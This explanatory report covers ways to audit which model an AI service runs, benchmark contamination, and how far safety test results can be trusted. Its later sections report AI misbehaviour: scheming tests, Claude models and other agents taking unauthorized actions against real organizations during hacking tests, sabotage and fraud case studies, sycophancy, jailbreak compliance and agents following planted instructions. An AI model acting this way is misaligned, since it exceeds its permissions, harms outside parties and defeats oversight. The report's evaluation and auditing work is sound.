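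Newer tests require less from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a 2025 method that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a reference model. It then ranks the service's answer among the others by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so clustering at one end across many prompts indicates that the models differ. Because the auditor never repeats a prompt, its requests look more like ordinary traffic.

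*AgentProv* (2026) adapts the idea to agents. The auditor gives the model situations in which it has to choose between tools, and compares how often it makes each choice with how often the reference model does. This test suits customers who use a model to act rather than write, but an agent could choose tools in the same proportions as the reference model and still do worse work with them.

### What token probabilities add

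Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of some of these probabilities, called *log probabilities*. An auditor can use them to detect a changed model with far fewer answers than the text alone would require. For example, if the original model gives a certain token a probability of 62% and the compressed version gives it 60%, an auditor who sees only text would need about 4,600 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while one who sees the probability needs a single answer, provided that the gap is larger than the normal variation between machines.

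Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured that variation on small Llama and Qwen models. They fed the models three-token sequences and recorded the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. They added up the differences between two sets of scores to get the distance between them. The first row of the table gives the distance due to hardware, and the other rows give the smallest distance they saw for each change.

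| Change to the model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from hardware variation | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

With a threshold of 15 to 20, the researchers could detect every change they tried, including the single training step. But the method requires scores for the whole vocabulary, which almost no commercial API returns. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. The auditor also needs the original weights to calculate what the probabilities should be, which rules out closed models. And a company that recognizes an audit can return genuine probabilities for the audit requests only.

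Pal and colleagues address that last problem by hiding the check. The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt, and the company computes on the encrypted text without knowing which tokens are the test. The test tokens add little computation, but computing on encrypted text is much slower than ordinary serving.

### Fingerprints of internal calculations

A company can also attach evidence to each answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the company records a compact fingerprint of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. A checker who has the weights runs the same text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Since the text already exists, the checker can process it all at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token.

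The fingerprint tolerates small differences between types of chip. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

Whoever checks a fingerprint needs the model's weights and a machine that can run them. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust an auditor with a copy. A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A company could have a cheap model write the answer and then run the real model over it once, which costs less than having the real model write it.

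Anchuri and colleagues reduce the checker's work by testing only a small part of the calculation. The company first commits to all the activations by publishing a short code that would no longer match if any activation changed. The checker then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks that each activation on the path follows from the previous layer and the correct weights. Checking isolated points didn't work well, because two models' activations tended to differ only in the late layers.

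Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. It is meant to catch a model that behaves quite differently from the right one, and it might miss a lightly compressed version. It also reveals some information about the weights. The researchers think it suits audits in which a company answers many requests and is penalized if caught, since even a modest chance of detection adds up over many requests.

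### Secure hardware

Some chips, including recent Nvidia data-center chips, support *attestation*, which lets a customer check what software is running on them. The software runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a *hash* of the software and weights, a short code that changes if any part of them does. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the developer published.

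Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by running Llama-3-8B with and without it on one Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip. With one request at a time, throughput fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943, or about 3%. Commercial use is closer to the 64-request test, so the slowdown looks manageable.

The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company running the model. Somebody also has to inspect the serving software, since a matching hash means little if the software could pass requests on to another model. Inspection is easier if the software is open source. The company has to agree to all this, and the customer cannot force it to.

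Attestation also wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's compiler fault, because the chip would have correctly attested to a faulty program. It would still help with test results, since if an evaluator had tested that exact program, the score would have included the fault's effects. But a company that uses three kinds of chip needs different software for each, and a test on one kind reveals little about faults in the software for the others.

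### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

A *zero-knowledge proof* is data that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the proof shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model.

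To commit to a model, the company runs its weights through a procedure that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. It then has no practical way to find other weights that match. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that committing takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

To prove how it produced each answer, the company records the calculations, including the matrix multiplications, the rounding and the choice of which parts of the network to use. It encodes this record so that a single false step would spread errors throughout. Hash functions then select random places in the encoded record, and the proof contains the data at those places. Because the hash depends on the record, the company can't know the places in advance and prepare only those.

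To check the proof, the customer needs the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof itself, but not the weights. Checking takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one thread. A valid proof reveals the model's architecture but not its weights.

Maverick activates only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and FlashProve's work grows with the number activated, which is one reason it is so much faster than earlier systems. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) reported speeds for much smaller models in *DeepProve*. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers Attestable, a rival to FlashProve. VerInf, an earlier system, had proved answers from Maverick, but on a single DGX Spark, a much less powerful machine than a data-center server.

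| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of a proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds |

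FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second, including prompt tokens, on one H100 by handling 24 requests together. The batch takes less than four minutes, and a single request alone takes 58 seconds. In a test that proved every token of the reply, the speed was about 39 reply tokens a second, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”* (Sun 2026, in Chinese).

Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as serving it, so a company would need many times more chips than it has now to prove every answer. The ratio may be somewhat lower for long answers because, as Sun explains, the comparison counts only the time ordinary servers take to read text, and they take longer per token to write it.

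An auditor can demand proofs for a random sample of requests instead of all of them. Suppose a company answers 20% of requests with a cheaper model, the rate at which Model Equality Testing stopped working in Cai and colleagues' experiment. If the auditor picks 30 past requests at random, the chance that the right model answered all of them is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Proving them one at a time would take about half an hour on one H100. The company must not know in advance which requests the auditor will choose, and it has to keep records of every request.

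### What FlashProve can't do yet

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, and Attestable's limit is about 16,000. Epoch AI found that one open model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA Diamond, an ordinary science benchmark, so both limits are too low to cover a reasoning model's answers to it.

The test version of Maverick also differed from what a company would normally serve. The team took weights already compressed to 4 bits and converted the model to whole-number arithmetic. Most services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently and can produce different tokens. A company would have to serve the whole-number version or explain why some honest answers fail the check.

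In the main test, each proof covered only the first token after the prompt and showed that it was the model's top choice. Services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Pal and colleagues point out that a company can then claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of appearing. They suggest also proving that the random draw was fair.

The proof also arrives after the answer, so if an attacker has tampered with the service, a customer may act on a malicious reply before the check fails. And an auditor can't use the system unless the company running the model cooperates.

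Mistakes in the system itself are another risk. Claude helped Anthropic build it, and the team used the proof checker Lean to verify the main security guarantees. But the paper, the Lean proofs and the running code are three separate versions, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that they agree, so someone has to compare them by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

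### Connecting the proof to the test

Even a faster FlashProve would not show that the served model is the one that was tested. A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but it doesn't tie the commitment to a test result. A developer could give evaluators one set of weights, then commit to and serve a cheaper set, and every customer's proof would still be valid. Secure hardware has the same limitation, because the chip attests to a hash but not to whether the evaluator saw the same one.

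To close the gap, the evaluator has to record the commitment when it runs the test. It would ask the developer for the commitment first, demand proofs for a random sample of the test answers, and publish the commitment alongside the score. Customers could then compare it with the commitment for their own answers. If the two differ, the score belongs to a different model. Any update, even a harmless one, changes the commitment, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still holds.

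A developer could also prove its own score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove that a model with fixed but private weights reached a stated result on a given dataset. The developer would publish the proof with the cryptographic commitment to the weights, and outsiders could check the score without access to the model. They would still have to judge whether the dataset was a good test.

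Weights are also only part of a served system. Many companies add private instructions to every conversation, and because a customer needs the complete input to check a proof, these companies would have to reveal the instructions or at least commit to them too. A product that can fall back to another model needs a commitment for each model that might answer, and evidence that its classifiers sent the request to the right one. FlashProve covers neither the instructions nor the classifiers, so for now an evaluator reporting on the whole product has to test it through the same app or API that customers use, and retest it after each change.

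## Leaked test questions and private test sets

Even when a tester knows which model answered and under which settings, the score can be misleading if the model had seen the questions before. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmarks, solutions and discussions of both.

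### Degrees of contamination

The simplest case is a model trained on an exact copy of a test question and its answer. It may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Paraphrases, such as a forum post discussing the question in different words, can have a similar effect. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026), a review of three Hungarian language-model projects, cites earlier research showing that rephrased test items also inflate scores.

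Training on *similar material* is harder to judge. A developer might write thousands of new puzzles in the style of a benchmark and train a model on them. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the training data contains none of the test questions, and the model may have become better at such puzzles. But its score will be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar problems, which some benchmarks are meant to measure.

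Claude Opus 5 may be an example. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, a record at the time. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes two of the games. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the same genre, though Witness can't identify what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out broader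 gains in reasoning.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its text. If the developer scores every new version on the same test and keeps only the changes that raise the score, information about the test gets into the model through those choices. Meta's private variants on LMArena raised the same worry. ARC Prize tells developers that its evaluations are not a tool for iterative development and that they shouldn't expect to keep optimizing against its feedback.

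### Why repeating the test doesn't help

Suppose a benchmark has 500 public questions. A model can work out the answers to 300 of them and has memorized the answers to 50 others. It scores 70%, although it can work out only 60% of the answers. An outsider who runs the same questions honestly will also get about 70%, because the model has still memorized those 50 answers. Running the test 16 times only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

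Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond closely match those of developers, but the questions are public, so the match is weak evidence of how the models would do on new science questions. Contamination can also distort rankings. A rival that could work out the same 300 answers but remembered only 10 others would score 62%, and customers would wrongly conclude it was the weaker model.

### Looking for leaked text

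A developer can search its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This finds copies, but it misses most paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't do this search, because developers rarely let them see the training data. A benchmark's makers can put a *canary string*, a unique code, in every file so that developers can more easily find those files and leave them out of the training data.

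Outsiders can instead prompt the model to see what test material it has memorized. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs it had curated in 2024. Developers then widely used the set in launch announcements. Each bug comes from an open-source project, and many developers train their models on such projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated probe of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each bug, GPT-5 received the problem and the original fix, then had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated how much the target revealed, and in the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away itself.

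For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 recreated a fix to a login function after seeing a short part of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a programmer had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini produced a task's description and the corrected line of code from the task's ID number alone.

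Recall alone doesn't show that memory raised the scores, but faults in the benchmark gave OpenAI further evidence. It reviewed 138 bug-fixing tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that the task hadn't given it, from the release notes of a later version of the program.

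If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks only because it remembered the fixes, memory added about six points to its score on the 500 tasks. That is about as much as the best reported score had risen in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A skilled model that didn't remember the fixes would also be unlikely to score much above 84%, because about 82 tasks had faulty tests or descriptions. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. On February 23, 2026, it stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. The evidence for contamination is strong, but OpenAI didn't measure how many points it added to each model's score.

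OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probe had found less leakage there, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The human reviewers had found 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was a test that was too easy to pass. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the total, had faults that should stop a good solution from passing, so the leading model must have passed some of them to score 80.3%. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them.

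### Using questions the model can't have seen

A tester can look for signs that a model remembers test problems by comparing its accuracy on problems published before and after its training data ends. If it solves 80% of the older problems and 55% of the newer ones, memory is a likely reason for the gap, unless the newer problems are harder. Each set of new problems is useful only for a while, because later models will train on data that includes it.

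The tester can also write a private set of questions that matches the public one in difficulty and style. The best-known early example is GSM1k, which imitates GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic problems on which many models scored highly by 2024. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) and matched them to the old ones on measures such as how often people solved them and how many steps a solution took. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to drop more.

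A drop of this kind gives an estimate of the inflation, with a margin of error. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 public questions and 82% on 400 new ones. Using the formula for the standard error of a score:

- public set: √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.95 points
- private set: √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) = 1.92 points
- difference: √(0.95² + 1.92²) = 2.1 points

The drop is 8 points, and 1.96 standard errors is 4.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. The two sets contain different questions, so the interval has to include data noise. Writing more questions would narrow it, but running the model more often wouldn't help much. With only 100 private questions, the interval would run from almost zero to 16 points.

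This estimate is right only if the two sets are equally hard. To check, the tester can run both sets on an older model whose training data ends before the public questions were published. If that model scores 70% on the public set and 67% on the new one, the new questions are probably about 3 points harder, and the estimated inflation falls to 5 points. But the older model's drop is uncertain too. If the errors in the two drops were independent, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 3.5 points, giving an interval from −2 to 12. The real interval would be somewhat narrower, because both models answered the same questions and part of the luck cancels out. Even so, the tester could no longer be confident that there was any inflation.

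ARC Prize makes a similar comparison between its public puzzles and its unpublished, semi-private ones. It accepts a new score from an outside team only if the two results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the sets differ in difficulty, and a wide limit can allow a fair amount of overfitting. ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time. If models start to do as well on the semi-private puzzles as on the public ones, the semi-private set may have leaked.

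GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how hard it can be to interpret a gap between public and private scores. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, so Sol should have scored lower on them. Sol may have benefited from material about the public games, or those games may not be harder for models. The gap could also be due to chance, since there are only 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones. If every game were either won or lost, the standard error of the difference would be almost 8 points, though partial credit for levels probably makes it smaller.

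### Hungarian models trained and tested on the same material

In most suspected cases, outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behavior, but ChatPULI's developers disclosed the contamination of their Hungarian chat model. They fine-tuned it on 44,626 examples, including 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a Hungarian language benchmark, and attributed part of its improvement to this earlier exposure to the benchmark.

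Osváth and colleagues call this a clear example of contamination. They work at the research institute that released ChatPULI, which makes their criticism more credible than a rival's would be. They couldn't say how many points the exposure added to the model's score. The developers hadn't said whether they reworded the prompts, and Osváth's team didn't rerun HuLU because it was designed for an older type of model that doesn't generate text.

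The reviewers also ran five translated benchmarks, and ChatPULI scored below Llama 3.1 8B, the model its developers had started from, on four of them. On arithmetic problems it scored 41.7% to Llama's 55.0%. It beat Llama on some other Hungarian tests, including one of short factual questions, where it scored 17.4% to Llama's 11.1%. The extra training seems to have improved some skills and damaged others, and the developers' HuLU results couldn't have shown which.

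The same review found a less direct overlap in the OTP models, which another Hungarian team trained from scratch. That team made two of its three benchmarks from its own training corpus, using forum comments to test sentiment and news articles to test topic classification. It didn't report whether it had removed the test documents from the training data. Even if it had, its models would have had more exposure to that kind of text than their competitors. Nobody outside the team can rerun the tests because it hasn't released the weights.

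The biggest correction in the review came from a change in test settings, not from leaked questions. The developers of a third model, Racka-4B, had reported average scores on translated benchmarks of 45.4 for their model and 45.3 for Qwen3-4B, the model they had adapted. In most of those tests, they had not let the models reason before answering. When Osváth and colleagues allowed it, Qwen3-4B led by 15.8 points.

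### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the benchmark and didn't publish most of them, so models couldn't learn them from the web. But an AI developer paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers.

Epoch AI approached several possible funders for its FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems. OpenAI owns them, and Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. Epoch set out these terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after contributors and researchers raised concerns.

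When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on December 20. That day, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, and in the fifth revision of its paper, Epoch added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a post on LessWrong said that the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems still didn't know of OpenAI's role. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

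Epoch acknowledged that it had handled this badly. Its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it said it should have told them systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that "we should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership from the start. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they agreed to take part.

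Disclosure didn't settle whether o3's score was fair. OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced the result. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such an agreement, and a developer that doesn't train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on a *held-out test set*, meaning questions kept from developers and the public.

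Epoch was still finalizing that set of 50 problems when it published its clarification. OpenAI would own the questions and receive them without the solutions, so its staff could in principle try to solve them but couldn't copy the answers from Epoch's files. Epoch later measured a much lower score for the released o3, but differences in computation explain that gap better than leaked answers do.

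A 50-problem holdout can reveal only a large advantage on the other 250 problems. For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points. Its score on the 250 would have to be roughly 12 points higher than its holdout score for the gap to be statistically significant.

By June 2026, OpenAI trailed on FrontierMath despite owning the benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier when Epoch ran it, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This suggests that access to the problems gave OpenAI no decisive advantage, but it may still have helped somewhat, since nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have scored without it.

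### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

When a tester uses a closed model through its API, the test questions go to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. If the developer keeps a copy, it could later train on the questions, or an employee could read them.

ARC Prize keeps two test sets unpublished to limit leakage. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize uses this set to score its competition and shares it with only a few trusted parties. It tests leading commercial models on the semi-private set, and requires every developer to agree to *zero data retention*, meaning that the developer keeps no copy of the puzzles. It still expects some leakage over time, so it also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

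Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 conflicted with that requirement. From June 9, 2026, the day it released the model, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for organizations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic said that by default its staff couldn't read the stored text, that a small group of approved reviewers could see it in cases such as a safety flag, and that a log recorded every access. Anthropic also said it would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

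ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its puzzles. The risk from one developer's 30-day copy was probably small, given these controls. But ARC Prize asks the same of every developer, and it can't make a puzzle private again after a leak. Because ARC Prize declined, the public had no verified ARC score for one of the strongest available models during the summer.

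Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its terms on September 1, adding protections for business customers alongside the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explained that customers would be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems would check it for misuse. Until that option was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

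By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's release date, so it doesn't show when ARC Prize ran the tests, but the September change probably made them possible. The newer system may not satisfy every tester, because a customer's questions still pass through Anthropic's servers while the model answers them.

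### Trusting whoever holds the questions

Under a zero-retention agreement, a developer promises not to keep the test questions, but the tester has no practical way to confirm that they were deleted. Readers also have to trust the tester, because they can't inspect the questions. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public, but the same faults in a private set might go unnoticed for years.

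ARC Prize has reduced this problem by having people try its puzzles. Two people attempted the original private set and scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle that ARC Prize kept. An outside panel of three academics also reviews its methods and security practices, but not every individual result.

Very high scores are still hard to interpret. The November results page lists ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all be able to solve nearly every puzzle in the set, or some may have learned from puzzles that leaked over the years, and outsiders can't examine the puzzles to find out. An organization with a private test set could publish a hash of the questions before testing begins and release the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that the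 questions hadn't changed, check them for errors, and test whether older models had memorized them.

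## Checking safety results

Developers also keep many of their safety tests private. Publishing the harmful requests would let others train models to refuse those exact requests and would show attackers which ones had worked. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an outsider writes similar requests and Astra refuses only 80% of them, the outsider's requests may be harder to refuse.

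The improvement over Sol may also depend on how OpenAI built the set. If OpenAI kept requests because they had got past Sol, the set would contain many of Sol's weaknesses and few of Astra's. Many safety results also describe versions that outsiders can't use.

### Grading a response

Deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgment. OpenAI (2025) faced this problem when it tested two Anthropic models on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. It used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, and another model graded the answers. The main score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, or roughly 120 answers, so grading a dozen of those wrongly could move the score by up to 10 points.

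Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader marked as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and said the landlord must apply them to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

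A scoring rule can also penalize good behavior. In another of OpenAI's tests, models were instructed to speak only in poems, and a simulated user described a friend having a severe allergic reaction. Every model stopped using poetry and gave plain medical advice. The test scored this as a failure to follow instructions, although OpenAI considered it the right response.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

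Suppose a developer says its model gives harmful help in fewer than 1% of attempts, and a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99ⁿ. The tester can reject a rate that high, at the usual 5% level, once this chance falls below 5%:

n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 clean trials. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly this number. The number rises quickly if the claim is stricter or if even one trial fails.

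| Claimed failure rate | Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 0 | 299 |
| below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 0 | 29,956 |

A model can meet the claim and still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so a fair tester would plan for more trials and allow a few failures. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, a true rate of 1% will be measured as about 0.5%, and the tester needs 598 trials with no recorded failures. Readers can't do this kind of calculation for Astra's changing hallucination rate without knowing the size of the test.

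The trials also have to resemble the situations the claim covers. OpenAI tested its own models and Claude for *scheming*, meaning deceptive behavior such as secretly breaking a promise to a supervisor. It ran each of 13 agent tasks 100 times. A model with no failures in all 1,300 runs would very probably have a failure rate below 1% on those tasks. But 13 tasks are a small sample of the situations an agent might meet, so as many as one in five similar situations could still trigger the behavior.

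An attacker can also keep trying. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, ten requests would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so this is only a rough guide.

### Searches that miss failures

A low reported rate of bad behavior may only reflect an incomplete search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling files for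 METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a failure it hadn't been testing for. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI learned of this when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems.

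Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of the 43 runs with that model (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%). The other models together had one such run in 79. A tester who ran Mythos 5 only five times would have had almost a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

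In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of whether a model would reveal a secret password in its instructions. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. OpenAI had developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, which should have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Even so, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

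The hallucination results depend on how the tester treats refusals. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's models refused far less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On one of the tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. If two models each got half of their attempted answers wrong, for example, one that answered 30% of the questions would have a hallucination rate of 15%, and one that answered all of them would have a rate of 50%.

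VentureBeat reported that Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, and found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more concerning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic was worried about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some degree of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except o3. OpenAI said its internal tests had given similar results for its reasoning models.

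These findings are more credible because some of them went against the tester's interest. Anthropic rated a rival's model above its own, and OpenAI identified grading errors that had made its models look better than Anthropic's. But the results were dated when they came out, since OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't tested. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better. In one test, the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI left out a separate channel for developers' instructions because Claude has no equivalent. With that channel, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98.

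Cooperation of this kind has continued. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The team includes researchers from Anthropic and AISI. One transcript can prove that a behavior is possible, but case studies don't measure how often it happens.

### US government tests of DeepSeek

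CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

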